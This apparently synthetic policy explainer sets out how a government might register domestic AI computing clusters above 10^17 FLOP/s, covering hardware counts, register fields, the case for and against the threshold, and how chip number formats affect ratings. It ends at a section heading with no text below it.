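# Mapping Domestic Computing Clusters Above 10^17 FLOP/s for Government Reporting

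## What the threshold measures and what a register contains

A register of computing clusters is a government's list of the large installations of AI hardware on its territory. Developers build the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in large data centers, so a government that knows where the chips are has a rough idea of who could be building or running such systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the usual argument for starting with hardware, which is that chips are physical objects that officials can find and count, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

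A register of computing clusters needs a cut-off to exclude small machines such as gaming computers. One option is 10^17 floating-point operations per second, a figure that comes from a policy proposal, not an enacted law.

### Chips, clusters and the two kinds of work

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are GPUs, which evolved from chips designed for computer graphics. The H100, made by the American company NVIDIA, is the usual standard of comparison. The size of a group of accelerators in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would have the same total speed.

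A cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one job. Sastry and colleagues count chips in different places as one cluster if they act as a single system, but note that operators usually keep the chips together in one large data center because communicating over distance reduces efficiency. A data center is a building that may hold one or more clusters, alongside a lot of ordinary computing unrelated to AI.

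Operators use clusters to train AI models and to run them. A model is a very large collection of numerical values called parameters. In training, the cluster passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model performs well. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Inference can also fill a large cluster, because operators can run many copies of a model at once. NVIDIA markets the H100 for both training and inference, and the hardware alone doesn't show which one a cluster is doing.

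### An amount and a speed

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The abbreviation appears in two quantities that people often confuse. FLOP on its own is an amount of computation, the total a job has used. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second. They relate as kilometres do to kilometres per hour:

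FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using the A100, the H100's predecessor. At 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds).

The abbreviations are also easy to confuse. Manufacturers write "teraFLOPS" for a speed (tera means 10^12, and the S stands for "per second"), while many policy texts write "FLOPs" for an amount. The 10^17 threshold often appears as "10^17 FLOP", without "per second". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for international AI agreements, correctly lists it as a processing speed.

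Without "per second", the threshold would be a total amount of computation rather than a rate, and it would cover almost everyone who has ever used a chip like the H100. One H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so it performs 10^17 FLOP in about 101 seconds. A student who rented one for four hours could perform more than a hundred times that amount.

A threshold based on an amount of computation has a second problem, which a larger number would not fix. An amount describes a single job, but a cluster runs one job after another, so any cluster left running long enough will pass any total. An owner could not know on the day of installation whether the duty to report applied. A threshold based on speed avoids this problem because speed is a property of the equipment and is known before anyone switches it on.

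Laws have used both quantities, the amount for models and the rate for clusters. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Heim and Koessler point out that the cluster threshold applies to the "mere possession" of infrastructure, whether its owner trains models on it or only runs them.

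### What 10^17 FLOP/s looks like

Converting the threshold into hardware starts with the manufacturer's datasheet. For 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, NVIDIA lists the main version of the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS. That figure is footnoted "with sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when a model's values include zeros in a suitable pattern. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, about 989 teraFLOPS, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Policy work usually uses this lower figure. For instance, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) equates 16 H100s with 15,840 teraFLOPS, or 990 each.

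Dividing 10^17 by 9.89 × 10^14 gives 101.1, so a cluster needs 102 H100s to reach the threshold. "About 100 H100s" is close enough for most purposes. An owner who used the headline figure on the datasheet would reach the threshold with 51 chips, so a reporting rule has to specify which of the two figures counts. It also has to specify the number format, which affects the count in the same way. It takes 321 A100s to reach the threshold, and fewer chips if they are newer than the H100.

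These are all peak speeds, the highest the chip can reach in theory. Real jobs run slower, by varying amounts.

H100s usually come in servers of eight. The smallest installation of whole servers above the threshold has thirteen of them, or 104 chips, with a combined peak of 1.03 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Each chip can draw up to 700 watts, so the chips alone can draw up to 73 kilowatts, and the rest of each server needs power too. NVIDIA's guide to its own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 133 kilowatts for thirteen. PNY, a distributor of NVIDIA's products, lists 11.3 kilowatts for the same machine, or 147 kilowatts for thirteen.

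Cooling requires additional power. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 0.1 megawatts for 100 H100-equivalents and note that such a facility fits inside a 12-metre container. A fair summary of these estimates is somewhat over 0.1 megawatts.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, as having 200,000 chips and drawing 300 megawatts. A cluster at the threshold has about 100 chips, so a register with this cut-off would include university and mid-sized company installations as well as the largest systems.

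### Capacity and use

A cluster's capacity is how much computation it could do, and its use is how much it did over a period such as a month or a year. The thirteen servers would perform about 9 × 10^21 FLOP if they ran at full speed for a day, but their capacity would be the same if they were switched off all day.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula for use that makes the gap easy to see:

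compute used (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. Two of the four terms, peak speed and the number of chips, describe equipment. They change only when someone installs or removes hardware, and an official can confirm them with a datasheet and a visit. The other two change with every job. To determine them, Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud providers compile allocation logs, billing records and utilization measurements for each customer, which is much more work for the provider and more intrusive for the customer.

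A register covers capacity first because declaring equipment takes an operator an afternoon and the declaration goes out of date slowly, whereas accounting for use takes continuous record-keeping. An entry therefore doesn't show whether somebody is training a dangerous model, which is what most worries a regulator, but it does identify who has the means to do so and whom to ask.

### A sample entry

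The entry below is invented. It describes the thirteen-server cluster from above.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Street address, building 2, hall B |
| Owner | Company A, registration number, parent company |
| Operator | Company B, registration number, duty contact |
| Chip type and count | NVIDIA H100 (SXM version), 104 chips in 13 servers |
| Network speed | 400 gigabits per second per chip |
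| Peak performance | 1.03 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, without sparsity |
| Power | 133 kilowatts maximum, cooling excluded |
| Date | In operation since 1 March 2026; confirmed 1 September 2026 |

**Location** must be where the chips are, not the company's head office. An agency can then send an inspector, check the entry against planning and electricity records, and reach the right building in an emergency. Location is also among the most sensitive fields. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity can reveal other strategic information.

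The **owner** field identifies who is responsible for the entry. The registration number and parent company matter more than the owner's name, because a group can hold five clusters through five subsidiaries, and the agency can add them up only if it knows the parent. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to collect similar details from buyers in high-risk cases, including shareholding percentages, and to screen those buyers against sanctions lists. A domestic agency could screen owners in the same way.

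The **operator** runs the machines and keeps the logs, so questions about use go to it. It is often a different company from the owner. Tenants, who rent time on the cluster, change too often to record in a field like this one. A register could follow the State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, a public tally of large clusters, which charts chips by owner or operator and lists renters separately so that no chip is counted twice.

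**Chip type and count** is the most important field to get right. Multiplying the count by the chip's specifications gives the cluster's peak performance, its memory and, roughly, its power. Memory arguably should count toward the threshold too. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* compares 50 A100s with 16 H100s, which run at nearly the same speed. The A100s hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as the H100s, so they have room for a much larger model. If a government later adopted a memory test, it could apply the test to existing entries that recorded chip type and count, but it would have to write to every owner again if it had recorded only speed.

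Inspectors can also check the count. Avellar and Grunewald describe inspections in which officials compare a random sample of serial numbers with the reported inventory. They add that export records are no substitute because the records show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today. An annex listing serial numbers for each register entry would provide that current inventory.

**Network speed** distinguishes a cluster from a warehouse of unconnected machines. Executive Order 14110 included a network-speed condition, but sources differ on the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives 100 gigabits per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives 300 for both the order and the rule the Commerce Department later proposed to implement it. The order probably set the figure at 100, and the proposed rule raised it to 300. The sample cluster meets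 both figures because each H100 in a DGX server has a 400-gigabit connection.

**Peak performance** determines whether the cluster belongs on the register. The agency should calculate it from the chip type and count instead of using the owner's total, because owners will choose different figures from the datasheet. Once every entry is calculated on the same basis, the agency can add them up and see how much of the country's capacity each company or region has.

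**Power** is mainly a cross-check. If the electricity meter for hall B shows a steady 400 kilowatts, 104 chips and their cooling are unlikely to account for it, and someone should ask what else is in the room. A low reading is much weaker evidence, because the chips may be either missing or idle.

**Date** needs two parts, when the cluster started operating and when its entry was last confirmed, because clusters grow and an undated count is hard to use after the next hardware delivery. Planned capacity also needs its own label. The Compute Index, for example, separates deployed, installing and announced capacity. An existing American scheme for data centers with pre-approved access to controlled chips requires inventory logs and a report every six months, which is one precedent for how often to confirm entries.

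Some private researchers have tried to gather most of these facts without legal powers. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a public database that has since been retired, covered more than 500 clusters, which Epoch AI estimated made up 10–20% of the world's total cluster performance as of March 2025. A government that wants data on the rest will have to make reporting mandatory.

### The order of the work

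The threshold comes first, because it determines how many owners must report and how small an installation officials must be able to find. The definition of a cluster comes next, because without one an owner of 104 chips could describe them as two groups of 52 and report neither. Lawmakers can draft a power to demand reports only after both are settled, since a statute has to specify who must report and what they must report.

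Once the agency has this power, it compiles the list. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter an international control regime through declarations. The same seems likely domestically, with records the state already holds filling some gaps. The agency then searches for undeclared clusters. After that, it measures how much computation tenants use, since it must first know which operators to ask. It checks the reports from the first declarations onward, for as long as the register exists.

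## Why the trigger is computing speed, and why 10^17

Every reporting duty needs a trigger, a fact about an owner or its equipment that brings the duty into force. For advanced AI, regulators usually choose computation as a stand-in for danger, because they can measure computation early and nobody can measure the danger of a system that doesn't exist yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023 and recommends its own compute threshold.

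### The case for counting computation

Heim and Koessler make a detailed case for using training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, as a legal trigger. Their case starts from scaling laws, which are patterns observed across many models. As training compute goes up, a model's error on its training task falls at a fairly predictable rate, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it. People will also rely on it more, so its mistakes will do more harm. Each of these links is only approximate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that there can be "occasional surprising leaps" in performance.

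A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the calculation takes little effort. Testing what a model can do, or estimating its risks directly, would track danger more closely, but these measures are hard to apply and generally require a model that already exists. Training compute is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. An outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can confirm the total without learning the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a high enough threshold won't affect small developers.

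The hardware is also hard to do without. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing resources used to train frontier models have roughly doubled every six months over the past decade.

Heim and Koessler write about models, and only some of their argument applies to clusters. A cluster's speed is even easier to establish than training compute, but it is less closely connected to capability. Training compute describes something a developer did or plans to do, whereas speed only limits what somebody could do in a given time, and the cluster could be used for other work, such as weather forecasting. Speed is also easier to game, because an owner can divide a cluster in two on paper without losing any computing power, while a developer who halves a training run loses capability.

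### Why a speed threshold accompanies a total

Several schemes use both kinds of threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds for four proposed international agreements, three of which limit both the total computation for a training run and the speed of a cluster. Executive Order 14110 also used both.

One reason to set a threshold for computing speed as well as training compute is that the two put duties on different people. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a training licence for developers of models above 10^25 FLOP and a separate compute licence for cloud providers and data centers operating above 10^17 FLOP/s. A developer who wanted to hide a training run would then have to hide it from the operator too, or get the operator's help.

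The speed threshold also covers inference, the use of a model after training. A model's training total stays the same however many people use it, but the harm it could cause may depend on that number. Inference has no natural end, so a rate is the sensible way to limit it. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference.

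Even a small cluster can do a lot of inference. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOP per parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word). At a tenth of its peak speed, a 10^17 FLOP/s cluster running a model with 100 billion parameters would process about 50,000 tokens per second, enough for a thousand copies of the model working at 50 tokens per second each. This is a rough estimate, since the real number would depend on memory and on how the operator groups requests.

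A speed threshold also avoids a dispute about which computation to count. After the main training run, known as pre-training, developers improve a model by training it further on selected examples or feedback. A recital in the EU's AI Act says the total computation should include this later work. Heim and Koessler disagree, partly because many companies fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to keep recalculating its total. The owner of 104 H100s doesn't need to settle this, because the chips' peak speed is the same at every stage of training.

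### Where 10^17 comes from

The 10^17 figure appears in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI for preventing the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in all areas. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would require a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit those above 10^19 FLOP/s. The corresponding thresholds for training are 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

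ControlAI's brief repeats the lower speed threshold, under which licensees would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. The stated purpose is to stop people from using large amounts of computing power for unregulated AI development. The brief doesn't explain why the threshold is 10^17 rather than 10^16 or 10^18. Neither does a British edition, also called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which has the same compute licence.

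Even ControlAI's own *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written for the UK, contains no threshold in FLOP or FLOP/s. It would let a minister designate individual providers of compute, giving priority to those with "a significant national share", and would require designated providers to report their total capacity. An owner of 104 H100s would be unlikely to be a priority for designation.

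Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present the bill on 8 September 2026, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). It is a private member's bill without government backing. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI as 'toolkit' developed to support AI projects* that such bills very rarely become law.

Proposals for other thresholds range from 16 chips to about 100,000. The H100 counts below use the 16-bit speed without sparsity.

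| Source | Speed threshold | Approximate H100s | Consequence above it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 16 H100s, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | Monitoring | Halt the development of superintelligence under an international agreement |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | Licence | Keep large-scale compute out of unregulated AI development |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | Licence | Supervise large systems below the level of a ban |
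| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | Prohibition | Prevent superintelligence |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | Prohibition | Prevent artificial general intelligence and superintelligence |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | Report to the government | Inform the government about the largest clusters |

The six thresholds in the table serve different purposes, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. The sources with the lowest thresholds propose stopping a technology altogether, while the executive order only called for information from owners. A government that uses 10^17 for a register takes that threshold from a licensing scheme and attaches a much lighter duty to it.

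### How long a threshold cluster would need

The connection between the two kinds of threshold is time. Dividing a training total by a cluster's peak speed times its utilization gives the number of seconds the training would take. For a well-run training job, 40% utilization is a reasonable assumption:

seconds = training compute ÷ (0.4 × peak FLOP/s)

At 40% utilization, a 10^17 FLOP/s cluster would run at 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to perform 10^24 FLOP. Halving the utilization would double the time.

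| Cluster | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Training runs longer than about a year make little sense, because chips wear out and better methods make the work outdated. So an owner with a single cluster at the 10^17 FLOP/s threshold could train a model of 10^24 FLOP from scratch, but not realistically one of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, which would take the same cluster almost 400 years.

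The table also shows how long a cluster just below each scheme's speed threshold would take to reach its training threshold. Under Executive Order 14110, such a cluster could have trained a model at the reporting level of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so the cluster threshold would have given the government almost no advance warning of the model. Under *A Narrow Path*, the largest unlicensed cluster would need eight years to reach the 10^25 FLOP that requires a training licence. The plan's prohibition levels, 10^19 and 10^27, also give eight years. Both of Aguirre's pairs of thresholds give about 290 days.

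The repeated ratios may be deliberate or may come from choosing round powers of ten. Either way, 10^17 FLOP/s is a far lower threshold than a regulator would need if its only worry were one owner training one very large model from scratch, so a government that adopts it needs some other reason for setting the threshold there.

### The case for a low threshold

Algorithmic progress is the most common reason given for lowering the threshold. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a given cluster can produce more capable models each year without new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold meant to cover dangerous capabilities has to fall over time.

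How quickly a cluster at the threshold becomes a concern depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. That rate is uncertain, so it's better to try several. Suppose that a single cluster at the threshold needs eight years today to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and that a regulator starts worrying when the time drops to one year. If the compute needed for that capability halves every year, the regulator has three years. If it falls by two-thirds every year, the regulator has a little under two years, and if it falls tenfold, about eleven months. With a threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, the regulator has no time to spare, because a cluster at the threshold could already match the model in under a year.

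Post-training is a stronger argument because it applies today. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. These improvements usually take around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and the highest share Heim and Koessler know of for a large model is about 14%. These figures are from 2024, and developers have since moved much more of their effort into post-training, so 1% is probably too low for the leading models. The 1% figure is still a useful guide to what a smaller group could do with somebody else's model.

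Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, and anyone can download it. The owner of a 10^17 FLOP/s cluster could never have trained it, but could use 1% of that amount, 10^23 FLOP, to modify it in 29 days. Using 14% would take a little over 13 months. The new training might make the model better at finding security flaws, or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose separately prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

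This gives 10^17 a justification that ControlAI's brief doesn't supply. A cluster that can perform 10^23 FLOP in thirty days at 40% utilization has a peak speed of 9.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 10^17. There is no sign that ControlAI got the number this way. But unlike "one hundred chips", "big enough to substantially modify a leading model within a month" is a standard that a minister could defend in public.

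Another reason for a low threshold is that someone could pool unreported clusters. Ten clusters just under 10^17 FLOP/s have a combined speed of nearly 10^18 FLOP/s, and together they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days if connecting them didn't slow them down. Distant clusters do exchange data slowly, but Koopmanschap and Barten list training methods that need less communication as one of the trends that make thresholds harder to maintain. A low threshold makes pooling more laborious, because it would take about a thousand clusters just under 10^17 FLOP/s to match one just under 10^20.

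Some proposals would set the limit lower still. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes allowing individuals about eight unmonitored H100s. A page on that site, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, argues that it isn't worth trying to find out exactly how large a data center can safely be, because a limit that is too high "means everyone dies", while one that is too low holds up a few people's projects.

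That argument for a very low limit depends on believing that a slightly larger cluster could plausibly end in human extinction, which most governments don't believe. But a weaker version works for a register. If an unnecessary entry takes an owner an afternoon and a missing one could hide a serious misuse, a government should tolerate many unnecessary entries.

### The case against

The most practical objection is that the threshold could cover many owners. At the price listed on the same website, at least $270,000 for nine H100s, the chips for a threshold cluster cost about $3 million. A university, a hospital group, a bank or a start-up with one good funding round could easily afford that, and none of them is training frontier models at that scale.

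Nobody has published a count of clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s, but the number of data centers gives a rough idea of the maximum. In a 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power of 100 H100s. They estimated that 335 to 1,325 were above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10^19 FLOP/s.

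For a country with 5% of the world's data centers, this would mean 500 to 1,500 sites at the lower level and 17 to 66 at the higher one. The first range overestimates the number of register entries in one respect, because most data centers hold ordinary servers and few or no AI chips. But it also misses some sites, because the estimates predate most of the recent construction and cover only facilities that count as data centers, which excludes a room of servers in a physics department. Pilz and Heim warned that their figure for the larger sites probably missed company-owned and Chinese facilities.

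A few hundred entries would be manageable. Even if a thousand owners each spent half a day on a declaration twice a year, the total would be about 1,000 working days a year, or four or five full-time jobs across a whole country. Compute licensing would take much more work because hardware tracking and customer checks need permanent staff, and a university that lends time on its cluster to forty research groups would have to run those checks on its own researchers. The objection about numbers is therefore a strong argument against licensing at 10^17, but only a weak one against reporting.

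If the threshold stays at 10^17 FLOP/s, it will cover smaller clusters as chips improve. Reaching that speed took 321 A100s, but only 102 H100s, the next generation. If two more generations brought the same improvement, it would take 32 chips and then 11. A register meant for data centers would gradually fill with individual servers, and the agency would have to look for ever smaller sites, which are harder to find.

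The deeper objection is that compute is a poor guide to risk. Sara Hooker questioned the connection in a 2024 paper and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article from another law firm, Cravath, lists what determines a training total: the amount and type of data, the model's architecture and size, and the training method. None of these measures harm, so a model that designs proteins and one that edits holiday photographs could have the same training total of 10^24 FLOP.

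The problem is worse for clusters, since speed is only a guide to possible compute, which is only a guide to capability. Heim and Koessler largely accept the criticism as it applies to models. They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm", but they disagree with Hooker about what follows from this.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating developers as organisations instead. The trigger might be a company's total annual spending on AI research or on compute. This would help with pooling, because a company with ten small clusters couldn't avoid the duty by keeping each one under a threshold. It would be less useful for finding unknown actors. A regulator learns about spending from companies it already knows, and a newcomer with $3 million of chips would be far below any spending trigger meant for the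 leading laboratories. The two approaches work reasonably well together, because a government with parent companies on its register could check each group's total capacity against its declared spending.

### A threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer the critics mainly by limiting what a compute threshold decides. They want regulators to use it as a cheap initial filter, so that crossing it leads to notification and further assessment. More accurate but more expensive tests, such as evaluations of what a model can do, should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

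To filter clusters, the agency would first read the entries from owners above 10^17 FLOP/s and set most of them aside. It would then put further questions to the few operators whose size, customers or rapid growth gave it a reason to, and only their answers could lead to stricter duties. A hospital group with 104 H100s would fill in its form and probably get no further questions.

This answers the half of the objection about risk that concerns harmless clusters, since a filter that catches them causes only some paperwork. It doesn't help with dangerous work on clusters below the threshold, which the agency would never see. The only remedies for that are a lower threshold, with all the drawbacks above, or rules that apply regardless of size. The bans on certain AI capabilities in ControlAI's brief are rules of this kind, because they would also cover models below the licensing thresholds.

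The filter argument also fails if lawmakers later attach heavier duties to the same threshold. A legislature with a list of every cluster above 10^17 FLOP/s will be tempted to use it for licensing, taxes or energy rules, even though the threshold will be no better at identifying risk than before. A statute could guard against this by stating that being on the register doesn't by itself justify any duty beyond reporting.

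### Revising the number

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, concedes in its comments on a draft California report about frontier models that nothing much changes when a developer crosses "some talismanic number". Governments set thresholds in every field anyway, because a threshold keeps a rule narrow and proportionate. LawAI adds that lawmakers will probably have to update the thresholds, since improvements in chips and algorithms can make them obsolete.

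Updating doesn't always mean lowering. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a training threshold in either direction, and most of them apply to clusters:

- Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because less compute then produces the same capability.
- Evidence that models or clusters above the threshold pose little risk is a reason to raise it.
- Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they bring in owners with fewer resources and make oversight more expensive.
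- More numerous or more capable attackers would be a reason to lower it, and a society better able to withstand attacks would be a reason to raise it.

Better algorithms and cheaper chips tend to arrive together, so the agency would face pressure each year both to lower the threshold and to raise it. It needs a rule for deciding, or it will set the threshold to suit whoever lobbied most recently.

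The law could use the thirty-day standard described above. It would state its purpose as registering any cluster that could perform a specified amount of computation within thirty days at 40% utilization. The agency would set the amount, starting at 10^23 FLOP, and publish the resulting speed. If tests showed that 10^22 FLOP of post-training was enough to give a public model a dangerous new skill, the threshold would fall to about 10^16 FLOP/s, or ten H100s. If they showed nothing of concern below 10^24 FLOP, it would rise to about 10^18 FLOP/s. Critics could then debate the evidence for the amount, which would be more productive than debating round numbers.

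The example of ten H100s also shows that there is a limit to how far the threshold can usefully be lowered. At that level, the duty would apply to an owner with two standard servers, and the number of owners covered would rise steeply. The government would then have to consider whether to regulate chips at the point of sale or concentrate on who publishes powerful models.

The statute should set out the purpose and the formula, and the number should go in regulations that a minister can change. ControlAI's brief similarly leaves key thresholds to an expert board, and its bill leaves most of the detail to regulations. By default, those regulations would stand unless Parliament objected. The bill also requires a review of the register at least once a year. An annual review would suit the threshold too, since at the rates of progress above, a number left unreviewed for three years could be off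 by a factor of eight to twenty-seven.

Raising the threshold is easy, because the agency only has to tell some owners that they can stop reporting. Lowering it creates duties for people who have never heard of the register. The agency has to find a way to reach them and give them notice and a transition period of perhaps six months. This is a reason to start somewhat low and raise the threshold later if the first year's entries aren't useful.

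## Deciding what counts as one cluster and who reports it

An owner may be able to stay off the register by describing their chips differently rather than hiding them. The same hardware can be above or below 10^17 FLOP/s depending on the arithmetic used to rate it and on where one cluster ends and the next begins. If the definition leaves either point open, owners can choose the interpretation that keeps them below the threshold.

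### The number format

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each value in a calculation. Halving the bits makes the values less precise but usually doubles how many the chip can process each second. Sparsity typically doubles the listed speed again, and engineers call a speed without it "dense".

The table below gives the number of chips needed to reach 10^17 FLOP/s (100 petaFLOPS) at dense speeds, with the number at sparse speeds in brackets for the four older chips. The H100 row uses NVIDIA's current product page, and the B200, B300 and Rubin rows use NVIDIA's listed speeds for eight-chip servers. The other two chips are from AMD, which launched the MI355X in June 2025 and the MI455X in July 2026.

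| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM) | 102 (51) | 51 (26) | No 4-bit mode |
| NVIDIA B200 | 45 (23) | 23 (12) | 12 (6) |
| NVIDIA B300 | 45 (23) | 23 (12) | 8 (6) |
| AMD MI355X | 40 (20) | 20 (10) | 10 (5) |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 25 | 6 | 3 |
| AMD MI455X | 20 | 5 | 3 |

From the H100 to Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, 16-bit speed rose about fourfold and 8-bit speed almost ninefold. Much of chip makers' progress is in the shorter formats, so the choice of format matters more with each generation. An eight-chip B300 server runs at 18 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, less than a fifth of the threshold, but at 108 petaFLOPS at 4 bits, just over it.

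A single current rack, or cabinet of servers, crosses the threshold in all three formats. NVIDIA and AMD both now sell racks in which 72 accelerators work as a unit. NVIDIA lists its GB200 rack at 360 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, apparently with sparsity, which would make the dense speed 180. It lists the newer Vera Rubin rack at 288 petaFLOPS at 16 bits and 2,520 at 4 bits, both dense. AMD's Helios rack, with 72 MI455X chips, comes to about 360 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, and AMD (2026) lists it at up to 2,900 at 4 bits.

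Datasheets can also contradict each other. NVIDIA labels the GB300 rack's 8-bit speed of 720 petaFLOPS as "without sparsity", but in its B300 server specifications it labels nearly the same speed per chip as sparse. The server label is probably right, because the GB300 rack has the same 8-bit figure as the older GB200 rack. That figure can hardly be dense for the GB200, whose dense 4-bit speed is also 720 petaFLOPS.

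Smaller differences in rated speed also matter near the threshold. An early H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) rounds the sparse 16-bit speed up to 2,000 teraFLOPS. That implies a dense speed of 1,000 teraFLOPS, so 100 chips would reach the threshold instead of 102. The H100 NVL, a slower version of the chip, takes 120. An official list of ratings by exact version would settle which speed to use.

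### Fixing the format or weighting by it

The simplest rule for that list is to rate every chip by its dense speed at 16 bits. This would keep the threshold's meaning fixed and make entries comparable from year to year. But the rule ignores a chip's speed in shorter formats, which developers do use. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website assumes 8-bit training in its estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At 16 bits and the same utilization, it would take twice as long. A cluster at the threshold that needs 29 days for 10^23 FLOP at 16 bits would need about two weeks at 8 bits.

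The opposite approach is to take the highest speed a chip can reach in any format. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule under Executive Order 14110, would have done roughly this. It refers to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" operations per second for AI training, without sparsity, and doesn't name a format. It includes integer operations, so using whole-number arithmetic wouldn't exempt a chip. The rule would still have covered only very large installations because its threshold was 10^20, whereas three Rubin chips would be enough to reach 10^17.

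A compromise is to weight speed by bit length, as US export controls on AI chips do with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same measure and give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip performs each second without sparsity. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, a convention the Commerce proposal also states. For the H100 at 16 bits, the formula gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits is equivalent to a TPP of 1.6 million.

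Weighting speed by bit length works well for chips whose speed doubles each time the bits halve. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits, so the threshold is 45 chips whichever format the owner chooses. For the MI355X, it is 40 chips in every format. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 at 16 bits but 140,000 at 8 and 4 bits, so the rule has to name the format. The natural choice is the format that gives the highest TPP, which makes the threshold 12 Rubin chips instead of 25, and 10 MI455X chips instead of 20.

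The weights are somewhat arbitrary. A 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one, but a developer who has learned to train at 4 bits may get nearly as much from each operation. Scher and colleagues seem to allow for this in their limits on training runs, which count short-format operations in full. For a register, weighting still looks like the best of the three options. Owners can't change the result by choosing a format, and an eight-chip Rubin server stays at 70% of the threshold, so single servers remain outside the register for now.

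### Where one cluster ends

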